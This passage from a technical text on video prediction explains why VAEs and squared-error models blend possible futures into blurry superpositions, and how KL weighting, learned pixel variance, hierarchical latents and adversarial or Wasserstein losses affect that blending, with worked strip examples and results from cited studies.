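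Zhao, Song and Ermon (2017), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Variational Autoencoding Models*, add that the squared error left over at each $z$ is the sum of the pixel variances among the images that share that $z$. They trained a VAE with only two latent numbers on handwritten digits, so that every $z$ was a point on a plane, and mapped this variance across the plane. The decoder drew fuzzy digits where the variance was high and generally drew good ones where it was low.

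With absolute error, the weighted mean becomes a weighted median. If there are only two futures, each pixel takes its value from the one with more weight, so the decoder's output jumps from one sharp frame to the other where the weights cross one half. With three or more futures, the best frame can again match none of them. At a $z$ where none of the three places on the strip has more than half the weight, the best frame is black.

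### Two futures and one latent number

Suppose the encoder sends the future with the object at A to the Gaussian $\mathcal{N}(+m, s^2)$ and the future with the object at B to $\mathcal{N}(-m, s^2)$. The weight on A is then

$$w(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2mz/s^2}},$$

and the decoder's frame is $(w, 1-w)$. The weight rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as $z$ goes from negative to positive, so some values of $z$ must give a mixture. For example, with $m = 0.8$ and $s = 0.6$, drawing $z = 0.2$ produces two ghosts, one at 71% brightness and one at 29%.

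Call a frame mixed if the weaker future has more than 10% of the weight. This happens when

$$|z| < \frac{s^2 \ln 9}{2m},$$

which is 0.49 for these values. The standard Gaussian prior puts about 38% of its draws in that range. Moving the posteriors apart and narrowing them, to $m = 0.95$ and $s = 0.312$, shrinks the range to 0.11 and the share of mixed frames to about 9%.

The sharper encoder has a higher KL cost, however. For either future it is

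$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(m^2 + s^2 - 1\big) - \ln s,$$

which comes to 0.51 nats for the first pair of posteriors and 1.16 nats for the second. In both pairs $m^2 + s^2$ is very nearly 1, which is the cheapest way to reach a given ratio of $m$ to $s$.

| Encoder | KL cost (nats) | Reconstruction error | Mixed frames in training | Mixed frames when sampling from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
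| Ignores the future ($m=0$, $s=1$) | 0 | 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| $m=0.8$, $s=0.6$ | 0.51 | 0.133 | 29% | 38% |
| $m=0.95$, $s=0.312$ | 1.16 | 0.002 | 0.3% | 9% |
| One half of the prior for each future | 0.69 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

With the sharper Gaussian pair, only 0.3% of the encoder's codes fall in the mixed range, so mixed frames barely affect training and the reconstruction error is close to zero. At generation time, $z$ is drawn from the prior and falls in that range about 27 times as often. A VAE can therefore reconstruct futures almost perfectly and still produce a superposition in one sample out of eleven.

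In the last row, one future gets the positive half of the prior and the other gets the negative half. No Gaussian encoder can produce this split. Its KL divergence from the prior is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, which is less than that of the sharper Gaussian pair. Rezende and Viola prove that a VAE with unlimited capacity can converge to a solution of this kind, which divides the prior into equally probable regions, one per training example.

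### Pixel variance and the weight on the KL term

How far training separates the posteriors depends on the price of a nat relative to a unit of squared error. A Gaussian decoder that assumes a constant variance $\sigma^2$ at every pixel has the reconstruction term $\|y - G\|^2 / 2\sigma^2$. Give the KL term a weight $\lambda$ and multiply the whole loss by $2\sigma^2$, and it becomes

$$\|y - G(x,z)\|^2 + 2\lambda\sigma^2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

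The $\beta$ in the VAE loss is $2\lambda\sigma^2$, so doubling the assumed pixel variance has the same effect as doubling the KL weight. *Beta-Sigma VAE* (Kim and Lee, 2024) states the general rule that a model with KL weight $\lambda$ and constant variance $C$ trains the same way as one with weight 1 and variance $\lambda C$, except for the size of the training steps.

The three Gaussian encoders in the table have total losses of $0.5$ (ignoring the future), $0.133 + 0.51\beta$ (the overlapping pair) and $0.002 + 1.16\beta$ (the well-separated pair). The well-separated pair has the lowest loss when $\beta$ is below about 0.2, the overlapping pair when $\beta$ is between 0.2 and about 0.72, and the encoder that ignores the future when $\beta$ is higher.

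Once $\beta$ reaches 1, no encoder of any form can do better than ignoring the future. At a value of $z$ with weight $w$, knowing $z$ reduces the squared error by $2(w - \tfrac12)^2$. The information $z$ carries about the future is at least that large. It equals $\ln 2 - H(w)$ nats, where $H$ is the entropy of a coin with bias $w$. The KL term is on average at least as large as this information, so when $\beta \ge 1$ the KL penalty is on average at least as large as the reduction in error. A variance of 1 with a KL weight of 1, a common default, gives $\beta = 2$. The best VAE for this strip is then a deterministic predictor that outputs $(0.5, 0.5)$ for every $z$.

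The limit rises with the size of the object. If the object covers $k$ pixels and its two places don't overlap, every squared error is $k$ times larger while the KL terms stay the same, so $\beta$ acts like $\beta/k$ does for one pixel. With ten pixels, the default of 2 acts like 0.2, and separating the futures lowers the total loss. This suggests that a VAE will first stop separating futures that differ only in small objects or faint details, even where those differences matter to a viewer or a robot. Rezende and Viola describe the same effect for clusters of data points, where the decoder's outputs for neighbouring clusters merged abruptly as $\beta$ rose past certain critical values.

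An implementation can raise the effective $\beta$ by accident if it averages the squared error over pixels. Rybkin, Daniilidis and Levine (2020) point out in *Simple and Effective VAE Training with Calibrated Decoders* that common implementations do this, although the bound on the likelihood requires a sum. A colour frame of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, so averaging over them while still summing the KL term makes the effective $\beta$ 12,288 times larger.

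### Moving shapes in eight directions

Babaeizadeh and colleagues tested their video VAE, SV2P (stochastic variational video prediction), on the clips of shapes moving in one of eight directions. Their deterministic baseline predicted the average of all eight on these clips. Each clip has four frames and shows a triangle, rectangle or circle of random size and colour. The first frame shows everything except the direction in which the shape will move.

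When the encoder was given the true future, SV2P always predicted the right movement. With $z$ drawn from the prior, it usually predicted a single direction, and Babaeizadeh and colleagues never saw a shape move in a direction other than the original eight. But in some samples, the model predicted the average of more than one future. They attribute this mainly to overlapping posteriors, which make some values of $z$ ambiguous. This is an interpretation, since they did not count the mixed samples or measure the overlap, but it fits the two-future calculation well, in which reconstructions are nearly perfect while some draws from the prior land between the posteriors. SV2P had 64 latent numbers to encode eight directions, so a shortage of them is an unlikely cause.

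"Stochastic Variational Video Prediction" also trained its model, SV2P, on BAIR, a set of videos in which a robot arm pushes objects around a table. The arm's movements are hard to predict without the commands sent to it. The deterministic baseline blurred the arm out, while SV2P produced varied, coherent arm movements and objects that moved when pushed. On average, SV2P needed only three samples to produce one with a higher PSNR than the baseline's single prediction.

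### Ignored latent variables

Overlap is complete in posterior collapse, when the encoder gives every future the same posterior. The weights $w_i(z)$ are then all equal for equally likely futures, $z$ has no effect, and a decoder trained on squared error outputs the conditional mean again. On the strip, collapse is the best solution when $\beta$ is 1 or more, but training can also get stuck in it when better solutions exist.

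Babaeizadeh and colleagues found that simply training all parts of SV2P together usually had this result. An untrained encoder's codes say little about the future, so the decoder has no reason to use them. As long as the decoder ignores them, the encoder can reduce the loss only by moving its posteriors towards the prior. Their remedy was to train in three phases:

1. They switched the encoder off and drew $z$ at random, so that the decoder learned to predict frames without it.
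2. They switched the encoder on with the KL weight at zero. The encoder could now pass on as much as it liked about the future, and the reconstruction error became very low. But the posteriors were far from the prior, so the model was no use for generating video.
3. They slowly raised the KL weight. The divergence dropped suddenly and the reconstruction error went up, though it stayed below its level in the first phase.

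To test the procedure, they trained the model on BAIR five times with it and five times without. The final reconstruction error was consistently much lower with the procedure. Without it, the error varied widely between runs and was on average only slightly better than the deterministic baseline's. To distinguish eight equally likely directions without error, $z$ has to carry at least $\ln 8$, or 2.08 nats, so a working model's KL term can't literally converge to zero, although they describe such convergence as one sign of success.

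The encoder also needs the future frames as input during training. When Babaeizadeh and colleagues gave it only past frames, the model did not use the latent variables, because they contained no information the decoder did not already have.

Very powerful decoders lead to posterior collapse for a different reason. The VAE objective penalises both the distance between the model's distribution and that of the data, and the distance between the encoder's posterior and the true posterior under the model. Zhao and colleagues point out that a decoder able to match the data without $z$ can bring both distances to zero when $z$ carries no information about the data. They trained a VAE on handwritten digits using PixelCNN as the decoder, which generates images pixel by pixel, and the information in $z$ fell to zero. When they removed the KL term, $z$ stayed informative, but decoding random draws from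 the prior no longer gave sensible images.

Whether this kind of collapse causes blur depends on the decoder. An autoregressive decoder can still sample a single future without using $z$. A decoder that outputs one mean frame has no source of variety other than $z$, so after collapse its output superimposes all the possible futures.

### Disagreement about the cause

Many researchers blame the Gaussian pixel likelihood for the blur. Bredell, Flouris and colleagues (2023), in *Explicitly Minimizing the Blur Error of Variational Autoencoders*, make the case in terms of spatial frequencies. If the decoder's output is the true image blurred by a kernel $k$, the error at each frequency has the size

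$$|\mathcal{F}(x)|\,|1 - \mathcal{F}(k)|,$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform and $x$ here is the image. Blur removes mostly high frequencies, so the second factor is largest there. But in natural photographs, power falls roughly with the square of the frequency, which makes the first factor small. Broad shapes therefore dominate the squared error, and losing fine detail costs little. Bredell and colleagues replaced the uniform pixel variance with a covariance matrix that gives more weight to the frequencies blur suppresses. On face photographs and brain scans, they obtained sharper images than with several other reconstruction losses.

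Such a reweighting cannot remove a superposition directly, because for any fixed covariance, the frame that minimises the expected error is still the weighted mean of the futures that share $z$. The improvement must be indirect. A decoder of limited size may use more of its capacity for fine detail, or the encoder may learn to separate images that differ only in detail.

Rezende and Viola attribute the blur mainly to an inadequate posterior, rather than to the Gaussian likelihood alone. In their account, an encoder that does not separate the training examples spreads the decoder's weights over several of them. Zhao and colleagues similarly argue that a simple decoder needs an encoder that separates the examples, because the images that share a $z$ must be alike enough for one Gaussian to describe them. They also dispute the view that maximum likelihood itself causes the blur by favouring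 models that spread over too wide a range of images. They cite earlier experiments in which adversarially trained models produced much the same images whichever measure of distance between distributions they minimised.

Zhao and colleagues built a VAE that generates an image in several steps. At each step, the encoder supplies a new latent code, and the decoder uses it to improve the previous image. They prove that an additional code cannot, on average, increase the variance among the images that remain possible. When they trained the model only with squared error on pixels, its pictures of faces and bedrooms started out like those of an ordinary VAE and became sharper from step to step. Sharp images are therefore possible with the pixel loss that many people blame for blur. However, the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the encoder, because every step also gave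 the decoder another chance to improve the picture.

Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Failure Modes of Variational Autoencoders and Their Effects on Downstream Tasks*, show that better optimisation does not always help. They prove that the model with the best possible value of the VAE objective can still misrepresent the data. This happens when the correct model has posteriors that a Gaussian cannot match for much of the data, and no other accurate model has simpler ones. In one example, the data points lie along a figure of eight. Very low and very high values of $z$ both map to the crossing, where many of the points lie, so the true posterior there has two peaks. The VAE learned a distorted curve with simpler posteriors. A method that allows more complex posteriors came closer to the right shape.

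On the strip, each side is right for a different range of $\beta$. When $\beta$ is 1 or above, even the best possible encoder would ignore the future, so the mixed frames come from the assumed pixel variance or the KL weight. When $\beta$ is 0.4, the encoder that splits the prior in half has a total loss of 0.28, compared with 0.34 for the better of the two Gaussian pairs, so the mixed frames come from the Gaussian shape of the posterior.

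### Learning the pixel variance

Learning the variance from the data would cure the blur only if a badly chosen variance were the whole problem. The best single variance for a given encoder and decoder is the average squared error per pixel. Rybkin and colleagues calculate it from each batch of training data instead of learning it by gradient descent.

On the strip, this rule makes collapse much less favorable. A collapsed model has a total squared error of 0.5 over the strip's 100 pixels, or 0.005 per pixel. A shared variance of 0.005 means a $\beta$ of 0.01, at which separating the futures clearly gives a lower loss. As the error falls, so does the variance. Dai and Wipf (2019), in *Diagnosing and Enhancing VAE Models*, prove that when the encoder and decoder are flexible enough, a smaller variance can always lower the loss further, so the optimal variance tends to zero and the reconstructions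 become perfect. They suspect that fixing the variance near 1, as is usual, contributes to blurry samples.

Both groups compared fixed and learned variances using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which applies the FVD formula to single images. Lower scores are better, and scores from different studies are not comparable.

| Data | Study | Fixed variance | Learned variance |
|---|---|---|---|
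| Handwritten digits | Dai and Wipf | 52.0 | 54.5 |
| Clothing | Dai and Wipf | 84.6 | 60.0 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Dai and Wipf | 160.5 | 76.7 |
| Faces | Dai and Wipf | 55.9 | 60.5 |
| House numbers | Rybkin and colleagues | 112.5 | 27.3 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Rybkin and colleagues | 293.7 | 101.4 |
| Faces | Rybkin and colleagues | 186.5 | 60.3 |
| Robot arm videos (BAIR) | Rybkin and colleagues | 35.6 | 34.1 |

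Learning the variance often improves still images greatly, although in Dai and Wipf's tests it made digits and faces slightly worse. Tuning the KL weight by hand achieved most of the gain that Rybkin and colleagues found from learning the variance, with scores of 27.9 on house numbers, 103 on small photographs and 61.6 on faces. This is expected, because changing the variance is equivalent to changing the KL weight.

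In the only video test, which used Denton and Fergus's model, FID improved by just 4%. FID may be a poor measure here, because it scores each frame separately and much of each BAIR frame is a motionless table. Even so, there is little evidence that a better variance solves the problem of blended futures in video.

Giving every pixel its own variance made the BAIR score worse, at 42.0. Rybkin and colleagues suspect that the model then concentrates on the pixels it can predict well. This would be bad for uncertain futures, and the strip illustrates a possible reason. In a collapsed model, the two places where the object may appear each have a variance of 0.25, so $\beta$ is 0.5 for those pixels instead of 0.01. The model treats the pixels that distinguish the futures as noisy, so training pushes it less strongly to separate those futures.

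Even a shared variance can absorb some of the superposition, because its learned value includes any decoder error caused by overlapping posteriors. A higher variance then reduces the penalty for overlap. Yacoby and colleagues measured this bias on artificial data with a true noise variance of 0.01. Estimating the variance after training gave 0.014, and learning it along with the rest of the model gave 0.020.

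A low variance also leaves the gap between the codes used in training and those drawn from the prior. Dai and Wipf argue that as the variance approaches zero, the loss rewards smaller reconstruction errors so strongly that training does little to shape the distribution of the codes. They trained a second, small VAE on the first one's codes and used it to generate $z$. On the strip, drawing $z$ from the distribution of the sharper encoder's codes would cut the share of mixed frames from 9% to 0.3%. In their experiments, the second stage lowered FID on all four datasets, including the two where learning the variance had raised it. The scores fell to 12.6 for digits, 29.3 for clothing, 72.9 for small photographs and 44.4 for faces.

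Kim and Lee found the same gap in a different way. They distinguish poor reconstruction, in which the decoder blurs even images it has encoded, from poor generation, in which reconstructions are fairly clear but samples from the prior are not. Their best FID for faces was 126.4 with a constant variance and 90.8 with a learned one. Raising the KL weight to 10 while still learning the variance reduced it further, to 73.7, but made the model's likelihood on new images worse. Once the variance is free to adjust, the KL weight has the separate effect of bringing the codes closer to the prior.

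Rezende and Viola's method instead lets the user choose an acceptable reconstruction error, then adjusts the KL weight during training to meet it. On small photographs, this reduced the divergence between the overall distribution of codes and the prior from 725 to 45 nats.

### Larger and hierarchical models

*High Fidelity Video Prediction with Large Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) tests whether making a standard network as large as possible is enough to predict high-quality video, without optical flow or an adversarial loss. By the optimal-decoder formula, a larger decoder with the same encoder comes closer to $G^*(x,z)$, which still includes the superpositions. The larger decoder can remove blur caused by limited capacity, such as that in the reconstructions of Srivastava and colleagues. To remove ghosts of different futures, the model also needs an encoder that separates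 those futures better, or a prior that fits the codes better.

Lai and colleagues explain why a deeper encoder may not be enough. In a standard VAE, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each latent number, so the posterior for any one input is a single Gaussian, however many layers the encoder has. The posterior can't take a shape such as half of the prior.

A hierarchical VAE changes the family of distributions by stacking several sets of latent variables. Generation begins at the top, and each set determines the distribution of the one below:

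$$p(y, z_1, \dots, z_L) = p(y \mid z_1)\, p(z_1 \mid z_2) \cdots p(z_{L-1} \mid z_L)\, p(z_L).$$

For a video of a ball about to fall to one side or the other, $z_2$ might determine the side and $z_1$ the exact path. The distribution of $z_1$ can then have two peaks with little between them, even though each step is Gaussian. As a result, far fewer samples land between the two futures. Dai and Wipf's second VAE did much the same for their codes.

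Hierarchical models are harder to train. Lai and colleagues note that the lower layers and the decoder may already reconstruct the data well, which leaves the upper layers with little to learn. The top latent variables, which one would expect to encode the choice between very different futures, can therefore go unused.

Hierarchical VAEs still need a well-chosen pixel variance. Rybkin and colleagues tested them on faces and small photographs. With the variance fixed at 1, the models had FID scores of 186.5 and 293.7, the worst of the Gaussian decoders compared. Learning one extra parameter, the shared variance, reduced both scores by about two thirds.

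## How an adversarial loss penalises the average

The pixel losses discussed so far compare a prediction with the one future recorded in the data set. An adversarial loss replaces this comparison with a learned test of whether the prediction looks like a real continuation of the past frames. A realistic video of the ball falling the other way can therefore have a low adversarial loss despite its high pixel loss.

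### One round of training

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method for single images. Mathieu and colleagues adapted it to video by also giving the discriminator the past frames. One round of their training has three steps:

1. The generator receives the past frames $x$ of a clip and predicts the next frame, $\hat y = G(x)$.
2. The discriminator receives two sequences, the past with the true next frame and the past with the predicted one. Its target is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. A gradient step on its weights lowers $-\ln D(x,y) - \ln(1 - D(x,\hat y))$, while the generator's weights stay fixed.
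3. The generator makes a prediction for a different clip. This time the discriminator stays fixed, and a gradient step on the generator's weights lowers $-\ln D(x,\hat y)$.

In the third step, the gradient reaches the generator's weights $\theta$ through the discriminator:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\big[-\ln D(x,\hat y)\big] = -\frac{1}{D(x,\hat y)}\;\frac{\partial D(x,\hat y)}{\partial \hat y}\;\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial\theta}.$$

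For each pixel of the predicted frame, the middle factor has one entry, giving how much the discriminator's output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The true next frame does not appear in the formula, so it affects the generator only through what the discriminator has learned from it and other real frames. The formula does include the past frames, so the discriminator can also reject a sharp frame that does not continue the clip.

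The original objective has the generator minimise $\ln(1-D)$ instead of $-\ln D$. Goodfellow and colleagues found that this gives too little gradient early in training, when the discriminator easily recognises the generator's poor output. If $D$ is the sigmoid of a raw score $s$, the slope with respect to $s$ is $-D$ for $\ln(1-D)$ and $-(1-D)$ for $-\ln D$. At $D = 0.01$, the slope of $-\ln D$ is therefore 99 times as steep.

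### Judging pixels together

Suppose a strip of 100 pixels has one white pixel, which is equally likely to be in either of two places. The average of the two possible strips has 98 pixels exactly right and the other two off by half, and no other prediction has a lower expected squared error. But a discriminator can reject this average every time, because real strips never contain a grey pixel. Mathieu and colleagues make the same argument about any past with two equally likely futures. They argue that the past followed by the average of the two futures is not a likely sequence, so the discriminator can easily recognise it, and only the two real futures will pass.

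Photographs contain many grey pixels, so the discriminator has to examine combinations of pixels. It has to do the same with the model that tosses a separate coin for each place on the strip, because that model makes each pixel white half the time, as in the real data. A discriminator that examined one pixel at a time could only guess, but one that examines both together can reject every frame with two white pixels or none, which is half of the model's output. Similarly, every brightness in a blurred edge also occurs in real photographs, but neighbouring pixels differ sharply across a real edge that is in focus.

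Lee and colleagues argue that adversarial losses overcome the limits of pixel losses because a discriminator that works on patches or whole frames can learn how pixels vary together, without assuming that they are independent. But if the patches are too small to contain both places on the strip, the discriminator cannot detect the extra object in a frame that has a full-brightness object at each place.

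### The strip with an ideal discriminator

How strongly does the adversarial loss favour a real future over the superposition? Suppose the discriminator is the best possible one for the current generator. For a frame with probability $p$ in the data and $g$ in the generator's output, it has to maximise $p\ln D + g\ln(1-D)$, which gives

$$D^* = \frac{p}{p+g}.$$

Goodfellow and colleagues put this back into the original objective and find that the generator's loss becomes

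$$-\ln 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p\,\|\,g), \qquad \mathrm{JSD}(p\,\|\,g) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(g\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac12(p+g).$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares each of two distributions with their average. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) gives its range as 0 to $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats. It is zero when the distributions are identical and $\ln 2$ when they have no outcome in common.

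A deterministic generator that outputs the superposition produces a frame that never occurs, so the divergence is 0.693. If it always draws the white pixel at A, its distribution over the two places is $(1, 0)$, the data's is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and the average is $(\tfrac34, \tfrac14)$. The divergence is then

$$\tfrac12\Big(\tfrac12\ln\tfrac23 + \tfrac12\ln 2\Big) + \tfrac12\ln\tfrac43 = \tfrac34\ln\tfrac43 \approx 0.216.$$

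| Output | Expected squared error | JSD (nats) | Ideal adversarial loss | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | **0.5** | 0.693 | 0 | 0.707 |
| White pixel always at A | 1 | 0.216 | −0.955 | 0.707 |
| Black strip | 1 | 0.693 | 0 | 1 |
| Place drawn at random | 1 | **0** | **−1.386** | **0** |

Changing from the superposition to a real future lowers the adversarial loss by 0.955 and raises the squared error by 0.5. If the total loss is squared error plus $\lambda$ times the adversarial loss, committing to one future has the lower total when

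$$\lambda > \frac{0.5}{0.955} \approx 0.52.$$

This threshold depends heavily on the scene. It is 0.89 with three equally likely places and 2.23 with eight, because with more places, each one covers less of the real distribution and committing to one raises the squared error further. The threshold also grows with the size of the object. For a ten-pixel object with two places that do not overlap, committing raises the squared error by 5, while the adversarial loss changes by the same 0.955 as before, so the threshold is 5.2. The same weight can therefore remove the superposition of a small object and leave that of a large one. Averaging the squared error over the strip's 100 pixels instead of summing it divides every threshold by 100.

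### An ideal Wasserstein critic

Other adversarial losses need not share this preference. A Wasserstein GAN replaces the discriminator with a critic $f$, which outputs a score instead of a probability. The score may change by at most one unit per unit of Euclidean distance between frames. Within that limit, the critic is trained to maximise the difference between the average scores of real and generated frames. The largest possible difference is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the generated frames would have to move for their distribution to match the real one.

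When the generator has only one output $a$, all the moves start from it, so the Wasserstein distance is the expected Euclidean distance $\mathbb{E}\|y-a\|$. The superposition is $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 0.707, from either future. A white pixel at A is right half the time and $\sqrt2$ away the other half, which also averages 0.707. An ideal critic therefore scores the two equally, and adding any amount of squared error would give the superposition the lower total loss. With three equally likely places, the superposition scores better even without squared error, at 0.816 against 0.943 for a single white pixel.

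In practice, Wasserstein GANs produce sharp images. Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, explain this by showing that real critics are far from ideal. They trained a critic for 300,000 steps on two fixed sets of 10,000 small photographs. The true distance between the sets was 41.21, and the critic's estimate, corrected for its steepness, was about a tenth of that. When they trained on photographs of faces, the standard method approximated the distance between batches poorly but produced realistic faces, while a method that approximated it very closely produced blurry ones. They attribute the blur mainly to the Euclidean distance between pixels on which the Wasserstein distance is based, and their result agrees with the strip example.

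They also conclude that GANs in general are not well described as minimising a distance between distributions. The same caution applies to the Jensen–Shannon figures above.

### What the ideal discriminator leaves out

The table compares finished outputs, but training has to pass through intermediate ones. On the strip, a frame with brightness 0.9 at A and 0.1 at B never occurs in the data, so its divergence is 0.693, the same as for the superposition. The divergence falls only when the frame exactly matches one in the data. An ideal discriminator would reject every intermediate frame with equal confidence and give the generator no direction, while the squared error would pull the generator's output back towards the mean.

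Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, prove that this problem is general. Real and generated images each occupy a thin region of the space of all possible images. These regions hardly ever overlap enough to matter, so a perfect discriminator exists, and its gradient is zero almost everywhere on both. To test this, they stopped training a generator after 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data and trained a new discriminator against it each time. The discriminator's accuracy sometimes reached 100% in fewer than 50 steps. With the original loss, the generator's gradient shrank quickly, in the best case by five orders of magnitude after 4,000 steps. With $-\ln D$, the gradient grew and became noisier, and following it made the images noticeably worse.

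Adversarial training therefore depends on an imperfect discriminator, whose output rises gradually as a frame becomes more realistic. Arjovsky and Bottou suggest adding random noise to both real and generated images so that their distributions overlap. But if the noise is much wider than the distance between the two real strips, the real distribution merges into a single hump centred on the superposition, which would then have the lowest divergence again.

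The ideal calculation also assumes that the discriminator has learned both possible futures of the same past. A data set records only one, so the discriminator has to learn from similar clips that the other was possible. If it memorised the recorded future of every clip, it would reject the other real future as firmly as it rejects the superposition. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that training the discriminator to completion on a finite data set would make it overfit. They alternated one discriminator step with one generator step instead.

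### The first adversarial video predictor

Mathieu and colleagues describe their 2015 model as the first application of adversarial training to video prediction. The generator receives four frames and predicts the fifth. A single convolution covers only a small neighbourhood, so the network works at four scales. It first predicts the frame at 4 by 4 pixels, then enlarges the result and adds a correction at 8 by 8, and so on up to 32 by 32. A discriminator at each scale scores the prediction. The generator has no random input, because adding noise made no difference to the results.

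They combined up to three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{adv}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_p\,\mathcal{L}_p + \lambda_{\text{gdl}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{gdl}}.$$

The adversarial model weighted the adversarial term at 0.05 and squared error at 1. The strip's threshold is far higher than 0.05, but it applies to the original loss, which changes by at most 1.386. Mathieu and colleagues used $-\ln D$, which has no upper limit. With this loss and an ideal discriminator, the superposition would have an infinite loss, so any positive weight would be enough.

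The third term is the gradient difference loss, which compares the contrast between neighbouring pixels in the two frames:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gdl}} = \sum_{(i,k)} \Big|\,|y_i-y_k| - |\hat y_i-\hat y_k|\,\Big|^{\alpha}.$$

The sum runs over all pairs of horizontally or vertically adjacent pixels $i$ and $k$. The loss targets blur directly and needs no second network. Its effect on an averaged frame depends on the scene. On the strip, when the two places aren't adjacent, it doesn't favour committing to one place. With $\alpha = 1$, the superposition and a single white pixel both have an expected loss of 2. With $\alpha = 2$, the superposition's expected loss is 1 and the single pixel's is still 2.

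The result is the opposite for the zebra pattern, because the two alignments of the stripes have their edges in the same places. The gradient difference loss ignores the direction of each contrast, so it is 0 for both alignments, while flat grey is penalised for every missing edge. Absolute error is 0.5 per pixel for grey and for either set of stripes, so adding the gradient difference loss gives stripes the lower total. This loss can preserve texture whose position is uncertain, but it cannot separate the ghosts of an object that may be in one of two places.

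Mathieu and colleagues trained their models on moving patches of 32 by 32 pixels cut from Sports1m, a large collection of sports videos. They tested the models on 378 videos from UCF101, a collection of human actions in which most of the picture usually stands still. The scores below cover only the moving areas. They fine-tuned the models marked "yes" on larger patches of 64 by 64 pixels.

| Training loss or baseline | Larger patches | PSNR, first frame | SSIM, first frame | PSNR, second frame |
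|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | no | 27.6 | 0.86 | 22.5 |
| Absolute error | no | 28.7 | 0.88 | 23.8 |
| Absolute error + gradient difference | no | 29.4 | 0.90 | 24.9 |
| Absolute error + gradient difference | yes | 29.9 | 0.90 | 26.4 |
| Adversarial + squared error | yes | 30.6 | 0.89 | 26.1 |
| Adversarial + squared error + gradient difference | yes | 31.5 | 0.91 | 28.0 |
| Copy of the last frame | – | 28.6 | 0.89 | 26.3 |
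| Optical flow | – | 31.6 | 0.93 | 28.2 |

The model with all three losses reached 32.0 decibels on the first frame after further training on UCF101 itself. Without that training, it was about level with the optical-flow baseline, which continues the motion visible in the past frames.

### Why adversarial training raised PSNR

The adversarial model's PSNR is 3 decibels higher than that of the network trained on squared error alone. This is surprising because PSNR is a measure of squared error, and Mathieu and colleagues also remark on it.

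The most likely explanation is again that the squared-error network was far from its optimum. It could have copied the last frame, so a network close to the conditional mean should score at least as well as copying. On the moving areas, this network scored 1 decibel lower than copying. Over whole frames, it reached only 20.1 decibels against 30.0 for copying, or roughly ten times the squared error, so it had not learned to reproduce even a still background accurately. Part of the problem may be that it was trained on sports videos and tested on mostly static ones.

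Fine-tuning on larger patches also favoured the adversarial models. Two models in the table differ only in this fine-tuning, which added 0.5 decibels on the first frame and 1.5 on the second. That leaves most of the first-frame gap unexplained, but no squared-error model had the same fine-tuning, so the table does not isolate the effect of the adversarial term. In a harder test, with eight frames predicted at once, the adversarial model scored 21.1 decibels on the first frame, compared with 18.3 for the squared-error model and 21.3 for the absolute-error model, so the adversarial loss was no better there than a simple change of pixel loss.

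Scoring only the moving areas also affects the size of the scores. Mathieu and colleagues set all other pixels to zero in both the true and predicted frames, so those pixels contributed no error. This hid the squared-error network's poor backgrounds and probably explains why it scored higher this way than on whole frames.

*Deep Learned Frame Prediction for Video Compression* (Sülün, 2018) reports a better-controlled comparison. Sülün trained a larger network on squared error for 400,000 steps, then for another 300,000 with an adversarial term added, at nearly the same relative weight that Mathieu and colleagues used. The frames became sharper and more realistic, but their PSNR fell, even though the network had trained for longer. Sülün then used both versions to compress eight standard test videos by storing only the difference between each predicted frame and the true one. The adversarial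 version did worse on all eight, with a PSNR 0.6 to 4.2 decibels lower at equal file sizes, and 1.5 lower on average. So when the squared-error network is well trained, it does score higher than the adversarial one, as theory predicts.

### Instability and the pixel loss as an anchor

The strip also shows why adversarial training on its own may never settle. Suppose a deterministic generator always draws the white pixel at A. The ideal discriminator then outputs 1/3 for A, which is more common in generated frames than in real ones, and 1 for B, which appears only in real frames. The generator can lower its loss by switching to B, but the discriminator's outputs then swap, and switching back lowers the loss again. The generator can never match the real distribution, because that would require drawing both.

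Mathieu and colleagues describe a similar cycle in real training. The generator can find frames that confuse the discriminator without resembling the true frame, the discriminator learns to reject them, and the generator moves on to other confusing frames. The convergence proof does not rule this out. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) points out that the proof assumes direct updates to the two functions, whereas real training can only adjust network weights.

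The usual remedy is to keep a pixel loss in the total. It doesn't favour A or B when they are equally likely, but it penalises frames that resemble neither, and it gives the generator a steady gradient when the discriminator's is weak or erratic. Lotter, Kreiman and Cox (2015), in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Structure using Predictive Generative Networks*, found that squared error stabilised and sped up training even when the adversarial weight was high. However, the pixel loss also constantly pulls predictions back towards the average, so the weighting has to balance sharp frames against stable training and a close match with the recorded future.

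The order of training also helps. Lotter and colleagues started their generator from a network already trained on squared error, and first trained the discriminator against a different generator with a high adversarial weight. Sülün chose a small discriminator because one as large as the generator usually outperformed the generator and made training unstable.

An experiment by Lotter and colleagues also shows the kind of detail an adversarial loss adds. Their network received five frames of a computer-generated face turning at a steady speed and predicted the sixth. When trained with squared error alone, it got the angle and general shape right but largely left out the eyes and ears. With an adversarial term added, it drew both. The motion was deterministic, so having several possible futures is unlikely to be the main cause of the missing features. Eyes and ears cover few pixels, so leaving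 them out adds little to the squared error.

When the adversarial version made mistakes, it often produced a realistic face that seemed to belong to a slightly different person. A higher adversarial weight made this worse. The discriminator received the earlier frames and could in principle have detected the change, but Lotter and colleagues note that people also find it hard to recognise a face from a new angle. A linear readout of the network's memory recovered the viewing angle and the main dimensions of face shape about equally well for both versions, so the extra detail did not mean that the adversarial version represented the face better.

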